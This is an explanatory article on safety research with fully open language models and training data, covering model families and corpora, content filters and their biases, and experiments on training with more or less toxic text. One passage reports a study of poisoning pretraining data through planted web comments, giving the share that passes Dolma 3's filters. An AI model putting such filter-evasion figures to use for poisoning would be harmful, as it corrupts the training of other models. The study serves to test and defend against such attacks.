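# Safety research on language models with fully open training data

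## What can be tested when the training data is known

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by running the program on an enormous quantity of text and correcting the numbers along the way. Most developers keep that text private. A few publish it with the weights and the code, and researchers call the result a fully open model. Outsiders can then investigate where an unsafe behaviour came from. If a model produces racial abuse or answers exam questions about dangerous viruses, they can look for documents that may have caused it, train another model without them, and see what changes.

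### Stages of training

Developers train a modern language model in several stages, and text that matters for safety can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the main stage, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in general text, mostly web pages. Olmo 3 is the third generation of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit institute in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came midtraining, which some papers call annealing, on 100 billion tokens that the team had selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. The team then used a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, to train it to handle long documents.

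At that point the developers have a base model, which continues text but has had little practice in answering requests. Post-training gives it that practice. Ettinger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests at this stage too. The stages can overlap. The midtraining text for Olmo 3 deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so the base model's behavior is not the product of raw web text alone.

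Pretraining accounts for most of the cost of training a model. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters (weights). Ettinger and colleagues trained it in about 56 days on 1,024 processors, with 47 of those days spent on the base model, and put the cost at $2.75 million. Changing the pretraining text of such a model and training it again would cost an outsider a similar amount, so experimenters usually retrain much smaller models.

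### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The provider can change such a system without notice, and outsiders cannot separate the model's own behaviour from the effects of the filters and hidden instructions around it. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, largely avoid both problems because anyone can download the weights, keep a fixed copy and inspect it. The paper concludes that open weights are enough for measuring what a model does and comparing it with others. Questions about the role of training data often also require the data itself or checkpoints, which are copies of the weights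 saved during training.

Even fully open models differ in how much their developers disclose about the training data. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, count a model as fully transparent if its developer releases the weights, the training pipeline and all or a large part of the data. Their list includes Ai2's models and also NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, although NVIDIA withheld text it had no right to redistribute. Some developers publish web addresses instead of the text, and the content at those addresses can change or disappear. Others include text written by another model, whose own training data may be secret. Each of these gaps weakens any claim that a certain kind of text was absent from training. Outsiders also have no practical way to confirm that the published weights came from the published data, so they still have to trust the developer.

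Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited 41 model releases, scoring each on 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 14 open-source releases averaged 16 points and the 27 open-weight releases averaged 5, though Islam and Zaman point out that the definitions of the two groups account for part of this gap. None of the open-weight releases met the criteria for replicable data or for access to the training code. No release in either group met the criterion for documenting the overlap between training text and test questions, but when the corpus is open, outsiders can at least work out that overlap.

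### The model families and their corpora

Pythia, which the non-profit group EleutherAI released in 2023, is the oldest model family still in wide use. Its models come in several sizes, share one training recipe and have public checkpoints. EleutherAI trained them on The Pile, a mixed corpus of 387 billion tokens.

OLMo, Ai2's first fully open family, followed in 2024 with a corpus called Dolma. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes three trillion tokens of English in more than four billion documents. About four fifths of the tokens come from web pages, and the rest come from code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, public-domain books and encyclopedias. OLMo's successor, OLMo 2, comes in sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest was trained for up to 6 trillion tokens, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2*. Olmo 3 has 7 or 32 billion parameters and a new pretraining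 corpus, Dolma 3, of about 6 trillion tokens. Ai2 also published the texts used for midtraining and post-training.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus. The first version, released in September 2025, comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The developers left out text from websites whose owners had opted out of crawling, and applied the opt-outs to older crawls as well. Version 1.5 continues the pretraining of those models and adds images and sound.

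Developers are still releasing fully open models, both large and small. In September 2026 an institute in Abu Dhabi released the K2 Horizon family, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Two months later Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes the suite as a successor to Pythia.

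### Counting, retraining and comparing

Researchers can do three things with known training data. The simplest is to count how often something occurs in it. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach studied whether a model unlearns frequent facts less easily than rare ones. They used OLMo-7B and pairs such as a country and its capital, or a book and its author. With the search tool infini-gram, they counted how often the two halves of each pair occur within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, OLMo's training data, and sorted the pairs into three equal groups by count. The typical pair in the most frequent group occurs at least 100 times as often as the typical pair in the least frequent one. Mosbach said in Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) that the team needed a model with respectable performance and accessible training data, and that OLMo had both.

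These counts only estimate exposure, because two names can appear close together in a passage that never states the fact linking them. The counts must also come from the text the model was trained on. Dolma has several versions, and OLMo-7B was trained on a later one than Soldaini and colleagues document in their paper. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released both the pool of cleaned source text (9 trillion tokens for pretraining) and the mix the model was trained on, in which some documents may be repeated. Counts from the pool would understate exposure to any repeated documents. Krishnan and colleagues left out the text used in OLMo's later fine-tuning, reasoning that Dolma's counts are far larger.

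It is also useful to confirm that test questions never appear in the training text, because a high score on questions the model has already seen may reflect memory. Michaelov and colleagues list unknown overlap between test questions and training text among the serious confounds. Ettinger and colleagues describe how researchers had been running reinforcement learning experiments on open-weight models with undisclosed midtraining text. If that text contains the evaluation questions, rewards unrelated to correct answers can work as well as real ones. For their own experiments, Ettinger and colleagues removed any reinforcement learning data that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining text.

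Researchers can also change the data and train again. Soldaini and colleagues did this to choose Dolma's filters. They trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on a baseline version of the data and again on a version with one change, keeping the architecture and settings identical. In one trial, they tested rules for removing badly formed web text. A single rule, which deletes paragraphs that do not end in punctuation, worked better alone than the full set it came from, and best when combined with a second set of rules. Inspecting the corpus could not have revealed this. To save money, they stopped each run at 150 billion tokens, about a twentieth of Dolma, so their comparisons describe the early part of training and are weaker evidence about a finished model.

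The third operation is comparison with a reference model, which is needed to interpret a retraining result. A reference model is trained in the same way but without the data in question or, in studies of filtering, with the data left in. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a public corpus, trained models on what remained, and trained a further model on the unfiltered text. Filtering shortens a corpus, and training on less text makes a model worse regardless of what was removed. They therefore trained the filtered models on part of the remaining text a second time, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. This makes the comparison slightly less clean, because the filtered models saw repeated text in place of the deleted text. They also trained the unfiltered model only until it correctly answered half the questions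 on a four-option biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right. If it had scored no better than guessing, a low score for the filtered models would not have shown that filtering had an effect.

Training results also vary by chance, because each run begins from a random starting point, the seed. Michaelov and colleagues recommend several runs with different seeds where the question allows it. With only one run per dataset, the difference between two models may be no larger than the difference between two runs on the same data.

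### Why open weights are not enough

For the first Llama, Meta named its training data sources and the proportion it drew from each. This was enough detail for the company Together Computer to build a public imitation of the corpus, RedPajama v1, although later checks found that it needed much more cleaning. Islam and Zaman found no equivalent breakdown in the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, though the Llama 3.1 report describes how the text was processed more fully than its predecessor does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Meta publishes the code for running its models but not the code for training them.

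Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain kind of forum post causes some of Llama 3.1's hateful behaviour. The researcher can count such posts only in some other corpus, which may or may not resemble Meta's, and cannot retrain Llama without the posts. The researcher can continue Llama's training on additional posts, but that tests the effect of late exposure on top of an unknown amount of earlier exposure. A model trained from scratch on other text is a poor comparison, because it differs from Llama in many ways besides the posts.

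When the training data is not public, *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) offers a partial workaround. It describes a method that uses only a model's weights to select a substitute training set from a large public collection, and reports that a model trained on this set performs nearly as well as the original. The method targets fine-tuning data, and the text it selects may differ from the real training text. This may not matter for building a similar model, but it usually matters for a safety question, because two corpora can lead to the same test scores even if only one contains the few hundred documents at issue.

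### Studying a released model, or training a new one

Researchers use open corpora in two ways. Some relate the behaviour of a released model to its public training corpus, as Krishnan and colleagues did with OLMo-7B. Others train their own models on a public corpus. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with Pythia's architecture from scratch, mainly on text from DCLM, a public corpus of web pages. Much of the safety research that depends on open data takes this second approach and uses no OLMo weights.

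A released model is realistic and researchers don't have to train it, but they have to accept its training data as it is. Facts that occur often in Dolma also tend to be famous and to appear in many wordings and settings, so if a model retains them more firmly, the number of exposures is only one possible reason. Training new models lets researchers control what each model is exposed to, but it takes computing time and the models are usually smaller, which leaves open how far the results carry over to larger systems.

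Krishnan and colleagues did both, which makes their paper more convincing. They first trained four small models, of 20 to 210 million parameters, on the biographies of 10,000 invented people. The biographies of one group appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording but with the same facts. Because none of these people were famous, a difference between the groups is much easier to attribute to repetition. They then used OLMo-7B to check whether the pattern holds for real facts in a model of ordinary size.

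### Four benchmarks

Several public tests recur in this research. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test knowledge that is harmless in itself but tends to go with dangerous knowledge. The biology part is called WMDP-Bio. ToxiGen is a large collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless, most of them without slurs. Researchers use it to test whether a model recognises hateful statements or produces more of them. RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model completes them, and an automatic classifier scores the completions for toxicity, so any bias in the classifier affects the scores.

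MMLU measures general knowledge with multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, from law to physics. Safety researchers use it mainly to check for side effects, such as a loss of chemistry knowledge caused by filtering. The check works only if the model would otherwise score above chance. According to Ai2, the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, so a loss of general knowledge would hardly show there.

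Safety researchers have drawn these kinds of evidence from open data:

- Counts of what a public corpus contains and of what content filters delete from it, which describe the text and leave the effect on a model to be inferred.
- Comparisons between models that differ in their training text, after researchers added or removed toxic, hazardous or poisoned documents.
- Unlearning tests, in which researchers try to remove knowledge from a finished model and know how often that knowledge occurred in training.
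- Traces from an unsafe answer back to the training examples that probably contributed to it.
- Safety evaluations of the released OLMo models, whose results others can set beside the published training data.

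## What content filters take out of open corpora

Before training a model, developers delete most of the web text they collect. Most of the deleted text is duplicated, garbled or in the wrong language, and a smaller share is text they consider harmful. When developers publish their filters along with the collected text, outsiders can rerun the filters, read what they remove and judge whether it should have been removed.

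### Dolma's filter for hateful and obscene text

Soldaini and colleagues trained two classifiers, programs that give a piece of text a score between 0 and 1, on Jigsaw Toxic Comments. This is a public set of forum comments, some of which carry one or more of six labels (toxic, severe toxic, threat, insult, obscene and identity hate). The positive examples were comments with any label other than obscene for the "hate" classifier, and comments with the obscene label for the "NSFW" (not safe for work) classifier. The NSFW classifier therefore detects toxic text on sexual or obscene subjects but not other sexual text.

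The team then split web pages into sentences, scored each sentence with both classifiers and deleted only those that scored above a threshold. This keeps the harmless part of a page that contains one abusive remark, but the filter scores each sentence without its context. It also detects only text that resembles an abusive forum comment, so a calm, well-written account of how to make something dangerous would pass.

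Toxicity scores clustered near 0 and 1, and the team tried two thresholds far apart. At 0.4, the filter removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. At 0.0004, which deletes a sentence for even a trace of toxicity, it removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. The team then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each filtered version and on unfiltered text, using the same short trials it used to test its rules on badly formed text. Models trained on filtered text did better than the one trained on unfiltered text, and the stricter threshold generally gave better results.

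The team nevertheless chose the lenient threshold, because the strict one would have left too little text to reach their target of two to three trillion tokens. They had not expected this shortage, which arose because the quality, content and deduplication filters removed largely different text, so their losses added up. In samples of 20 to 43 million documents, the correlations between the filters were generally low. One exception was a positive correlation between the filters for hate and personal information, probably because people direct hate speech at other people.

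The two sets of quality rules marked 15.2% and 22.7% of characters for removal. As a rough estimate, if all the filters acted independently, the quality rules and the lenient content filter would together leave about 61% of the text before deduplication. With the strict content filter instead, between 43% and 46% would remain. The shortage was avoidable because the team had downloaded only 25 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that had 97 snapshots by early 2024. Soldaini and colleagues planned to start later versions with more text and filter it more strictly.

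The team chose between the thresholds using eight tests of general ability, such as science questions and HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the sensible continuation of a passage. None of them measures whether a model produces abuse, so the experiment does not show how the choice of threshold affects safety.

The filter also did not cover the whole corpus. The team added the scientific papers, about 70 billion tokens, without filtering them. Reddit posts went through the same classifiers, and the team excluded 26,123 banned or NSFW forums.

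### What Dolma 3 filters

To build Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, were repetitive or contained common spam phrases. They then used a language filter to keep only English and applied a last set of rules to single sentences. These steps cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents, and deduplication cut it to 9.7 billion.

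Two further classifiers assigned each remaining document to one of 24 topics, including "Adult Content", and scored its quality, with chat transcripts and plain-language explanations among the examples of good text. The team chose each topic's share by training small models on different mixtures and comparing their benchmark results. This greatly raised the share of science and technology. Within each topic they favoured high-quality documents and repeated some of the best.

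The main account of this pipeline describes no classifier for toxic, hateful or hazardous text. The closest step is the blocklist of adult sites, which filters by address rather than page content. The team also filtered the academic PDFs for private information, such as bank statements and government ID numbers, and this removed 4.9% of the documents that had reached that stage. A well-written paper on a dangerous pathogen would pass all of these steps. Removing it requires a filter for the subject, like the one O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance*. This gap matters more for Dolma 3 than for Dolma, because the PDFs supply 805 billion tokens of Dolma 3's training mix.

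Because the Dolma 3 filters are public, outsiders can test them on their own text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a test on web pages that someone had added comments to. Of these pages, 28.8% passed the rules on addresses, length, symbols and repetition. A language filter passed 40.4% of those, and Dolma 3's quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% of the original pages. Deduplication made no difference. The filters check a page's form, language and quality, but not whether a comment is true or who wrote it.

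### Whose text the filters remove

Filters that remove harmful text can also remove too much text about certain people. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured this by running seven filters on the same web pages and counting whose names were removed. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They used software to find personal names, match them to Wikipedia pages and look them up in a database of 10.8 million people, which they had built mainly from Wikidata. The database lists each person's gender and origin. Its "post-colonial" group also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database, 79% of them of men.

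Two of the seven filters are word lists: one of obscene words, used earlier for the public web corpus C4, and one of terms from HateBase, a collection of hate speech vocabulary. Three are toxicity classifiers: Perspective API, profanity-check (used for The Pile) and Dolma's own. The last two are quality classifiers, which keep pages that resemble either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

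| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| HateBase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality, OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

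With every word list and toxicity classifier, the group that lost the most was a group of women. Dolma's classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women. The effect is consistent in direction but small. According to the table, Dolma's classifier lowers women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.4%. The OpenWebText quality filter, which removed more mentions of men, raises it to about 25%.

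The losses fall unevenly within each group. Among Western women, the harm filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, although that is not one of the five most common occupations of the Western women in the samples. Among post-colonial women, those who work as models were similarly overrepresented in the removed text. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing some of this text may do no harm. They also note that Wikipedia and CaLiGraph, a database built from Wikipedia's categories, contain more men and more Westerners, and that counting names misses people mentioned only by pronoun, nationality or description.

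The choice of classifier also affects which sentences a filter removes. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Perspective API 459. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Two developers could therefore both report that they had removed toxic text when they had removed mostly different sentences.

The quality filters did not reliably remove toxic text either. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and about nine in ten of those the harm filters had flagged (the paper gives 90.5% in one place and 93.5% in another). The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Quality filtering therefore increased the share of flagged sentences in the text, by about a quarter in the OpenWebText case.

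Filters can affect text by particular groups of people as well as text about them. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) reported that models altered to be less toxic handled African American English worse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) described a similar drawback for writing by and about marginalised groups. The AboutMe study (Lucy et al., 2024) used websites' "about me" pages to examine whose sites filters remove, and found that language filters can fail to recognise English from some parts of the world.

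Soldaini and colleagues checked Dolma's filters for both problems. The language filter kept every document in a collection of spoken and written English from nine countries. To test the toxicity classifier, they used Reddit forums for particular places as a stand-in for national dialects and assumed that truly toxic comments were equally common in each. The share of comments flagged as toxic differed by less than five percentage points between any two places, which they took as a sign of little or no bias. This is a weak test, because a gap of almost five points would be large for a filter that removed only 5.5% to 7.3% of the web text, and comparing countries cannot reveal bias against a dialect within one country.

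### Why an accurate filter still makes many mistakes

Most harmful categories are rare in a web corpus, which limits what any filter can do. Suppose that 1 document in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

If one million of a billion documents are hazardous, a filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones will remove 950,000 hazardous documents and 49.95 million harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, is about 1.9%, so it removes about 53 harmless documents for each hazardous one. Many of those harmless documents would probably come from a legitimate subject close to the hazardous subject, such as ordinary virology.

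Developers can pass the flagged documents through a second, slower classifier. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, precision rises to about 27%, and the number of harmless documents lost falls to 2.5 million. However, the number of hazardous documents left in the corpus nearly doubles, to 97,500.

Auditors can get a good estimate of a filter's precision by reading a few hundred of the documents it removed. Missed documents are much harder to count. After the first filter in the example, about 1 in 19,000 remaining documents is hazardous, so a person reading at random would need to read 19,000 on average to find one. Auditors therefore need a way to search the text that a filter has kept.

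### Searching a corpus for exact text

Infini-gram, which Krishnan and colleagues used to count facts in Dolma, finds every exact occurrence of a phrase in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Its index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there, so all copies of a phrase sit next to each other. The program finds the first and last copy by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions, and the distance between the two gives the count. An auditor can search for a slur or a sentence from a known hazardous document and, if the developer has released the corpus from both before and after filtering, compare the counts.

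OLMoTrace, an Ai2 tool, finds long passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data, and displays the documents that contain them. A match shows that the model was trained on the passage, but not that the passage caused the answer.

Soldaini and colleagues searched Dolma for exact copies of test questions and found six public test sets in full and more than 90% of several others. Many of the copies were in the code portion, because programmers store test sets in public repositories.

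A search for exact wording misses text that expresses the same thing in other words. A search for "heat the mixture for an hour" will not find "keep it hot for sixty minutes", and a misspelling, a translation or a changed line break can also hide a match. Ettinger and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed test questions from Olmo 3's midtraining text. Their tool looked for short runs of words shared with a test, then checked the surrounding text. The first version failed on the reading test SQuAD v2 because of an error in preparing the text, and it mishandled DROP, another reading test, whose items are short questions about a passage. The team fixed this by matching questions, answers and passages separately. They had the exact questions to search for, but an auditor looking for hazardous text seldom has the exact wording. A count of zero therefore shows only that the corpus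 contains no copy in that form. A high count is also hard to interpret, because a slur may appear in a court report or a dictionary.

### Filters that developers name without publishing

These checks depend on developers releasing the filter, the filtered text or both, and most release neither. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 reports on language models and datasets and found that most developers had not released the scripts needed to repeat their filtering. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions heuristics and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality text but gives little more detail. The survey lists ten models, including GPT-4, whose reports do not mention harm filtering. The GPT-4 entry appears to be a mistake, since Soldaini and colleagues found that OpenAI did describe removing erotic and other disallowed text with word lists and classifiers, but did not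 say how much it removed.

More recent reports can be just as brief. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, the passage on safety filtering lists NSFW content and sensitive personal information as targets. It does not give the classifier, the threshold or the amount of text removed, and it leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Readers cannot tell from such a list whose writing was removed, or whether the developer removed about 6% of the text or about a third, which are roughly the shares removed at Dolma's two thresholds.

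An audit describes only the text, even when the filter is published. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models, so their results don't show whether losing 0.9% of the mentions of Western women changes what a model writes about women. To find out whether a filter makes a model less abusive, or worse at recognising abuse, researchers have to train models and compare them with a reference model.

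## Training on more or less toxic text

Developers filter toxic text mainly because they expect a model trained on abuse to produce abuse. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) was the first large test of how often models do so. The researchers had five models write 25 continuations of each of the benchmark's openings, which come from OpenWebText, and counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective API scored it 0.5 or higher. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of harmless openings and 88% of toxic ones. For GPT-3, the figures were 50% and 87%.

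Gehman and colleagues then examined training text and found that about 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText scored as toxic, as did 4.3% of those in the private corpus OpenAI had used for GPT-2. To test the effect of such text, they continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 documents. Training on harmless documents lowered the rate of toxic continuations for harmless openings from 48% to 23%, and training on toxic documents raised it to 77%. This is good evidence that training text affects toxicity, but the extra training came after the model was finished. Nobody had yet removed toxic text from the main training run and measured what else changed.

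### What toxicity filters cost

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of The Pile and C4, using a copy of C4 without its usual word-list filter. For the toxicity experiments, they deleted every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold, and tried five thresholds. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which deletes the least toxic documents to raise the share of toxic ones.

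They measured toxic output from the pretrained models without fine-tuning. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on three collections of hateful and harmless statements and tested it on held-out examples. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions on unrelated subjects. The table gives their results for C4 as percentage changes from the model trained on the full corpus.

| Documents removed | Corpus kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
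|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but also worsened recognition of toxic text by a smaller amount. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a set of adversarial examples, where the score on the hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, the score fell by less than a point. Filtering the Pile had similar but weaker effects, with 31% less toxic output and 2.7% worse recognition at the strictest setting.

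Because of the cost, Longpre and colleagues did only one training run per dataset, so small differences should be read with caution. Their results list the model trained on full C4 twice, and its score on one recognition test is 91.2 beside the toxicity filters and 93.1 beside the quality filters. A change of one or two per cent is therefore no larger than the gap between two measurements of the same baseline. The steady decline in recognition across both corpora is more convincing than any single row. The fall in toxic output is far too large to be noise, but Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the output, so some abuse that it misses may have stayed in the training text and gone uncounted in the output.

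Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the question-answering losses may have come from training on less text overall rather than from removing toxic text. When Soldaini and colleagues built Dolma, their models instead did better after filtering, but they deleted single sentences rather than whole documents and tested the models without fine-tuning them on each task. Longpre and colleagues also found that filtering C4 for quality raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, which fits the audit finding that quality classifiers keep most of the sentences that harm filters flag.

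Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text when choosing pretraining data, since other methods can reduce toxic output after pretraining. They did not test whether a model pretrained on more toxic text would be less toxic after those methods were applied.

### Why exposure might help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, starting from an argument about how models store concepts. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, and text with more of the concept lies further along it. A model has to represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something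 harmless, pushing the model away from toxicity will disturb the harmless concept too.

Li and colleagues call the degree of overlap entanglement. Write the direction of each feature as a vector of length one. The entanglement of feature i is the largest absolute value of the dot product between its vector and that of any other feature:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every j other than i.

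A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, so researchers can adjust it without changing the others. A value of 1 means another feature lies on the same line. The measure uses the absolute value because researchers also can't separately adjust two features that point in exactly opposite directions.

With more features than dimensions, some entanglement is unavoidable. For N vectors of length one in M dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs, counting each vector with itself, add up to at least N²/M. Subtracting the N self-pairs, which contribute 1 each, and dividing by the N(N − 1) pairs that remain gives an average squared overlap of at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M). The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the square root of that average:

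largest E(i) ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

This is the Welch bound. Strictly, it applies to the most entangled feature, but Li and colleagues also use it as a lower bound for the average.

They then built a toy model to measure entanglement, using a four-layer transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with an internal space of only four dimensions. Its training text came from three Markov chains, which choose each symbol according to the one before. Each chain cycled through the same four symbols by its own rule, which gives four distinct sequences per chain and 12 in total. Each sequence counted as a feature, and with 12 features in four dimensions the bound was 0.43.

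Li and colleagues made one chain rarer than the others and trained ten models with different seeds at each level of rarity. When the chain was very rare, its sequences were much more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other chains, about 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text should separate toxicity poorly from other concepts.

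The analogy is loose because the toy features are interchangeable strings of symbols, whereas toxicity is a judgement that depends on words, target and context. Li and colleagues also point out that separating one feature more cleanly can push others closer together, so a clearer representation of toxicity may leave some other concept less distinct.

### The Olmo-1B experiment

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained models from scratch using the design of Ai2's one-billion-parameter OLMo. They used C4 as the clean text and took the toxic text from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two seeds for each mixture. The runs were small, each taking under 12 hours on 16 processors. Total training text grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion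 tokens, which would make the top mixture about 22% 4chan, so the percentages are approximate.

As the 4chan share rose, the models became steadily better at recognising toxic statements in ToxiGen, in line with Longpre and colleagues' results for the inverse filter. Li and colleagues also ran 8,960 ToxiGen statements through a model and trained a probe, or linear classifier, on the activations of each of its 384 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. A more accurate probe means that the head's activations separate toxic from harmless statements more clearly.

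Average probe accuracy was slightly higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference, presumably in percentage points. Li and colleagues put more weight on the fact that the 4chan model had more heads with very accurate probes, because their control method adjusts only the best heads. They did not calculate entanglement for these models, since nobody knows how many features a real language model has. Their claim that toxicity is less entangled in the 4chan models therefore rests on probe accuracy, which is related to entanglement but not the same.

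Li and colleagues used activation steering, which they call inference-time intervention, to control toxicity without changing the model's weights. They picked the heads whose probes best separate toxic from harmless text, then shifted the activations of those heads away from the toxic side each time the model produced a token. They shifted 30 heads at three strengths. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content, as well as two standard forms of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

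For each model, they generated continuations of 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API scored their toxicity from 0 to 100. To check general ability, they measured loss on ordinary web text, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token. The table compares the models trained without 4chan text to those trained with 10%. Lower numbers are better for both toxicity and loss.

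| Treatment | 0% 4chan: ToxiGen | 0% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 0% 4chan: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
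| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than its clean counterpart, but it was less toxic with any of the treatments. As the share of 4chan text increased, toxicity after steering fell until the share reached 10% and then rose, though it stayed below that of the clean model.

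The comparison looks less one-sided when the models have similar loss. Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss to 3.23, which means it gave the correct next token a little over half the probability it had before. It is fairer to compare strong steering of the clean model (loss 2.88) with medium steering of the 10% model (loss 2.85). The 10% model did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but the clean model did slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts (13.3 against 14.3). So the advantage of toxic training text under steering depends heavily on the test. The probes were trained on ToxiGen statements, which may explain some of the difference if Li and colleagues took their steering directions from the same probes.

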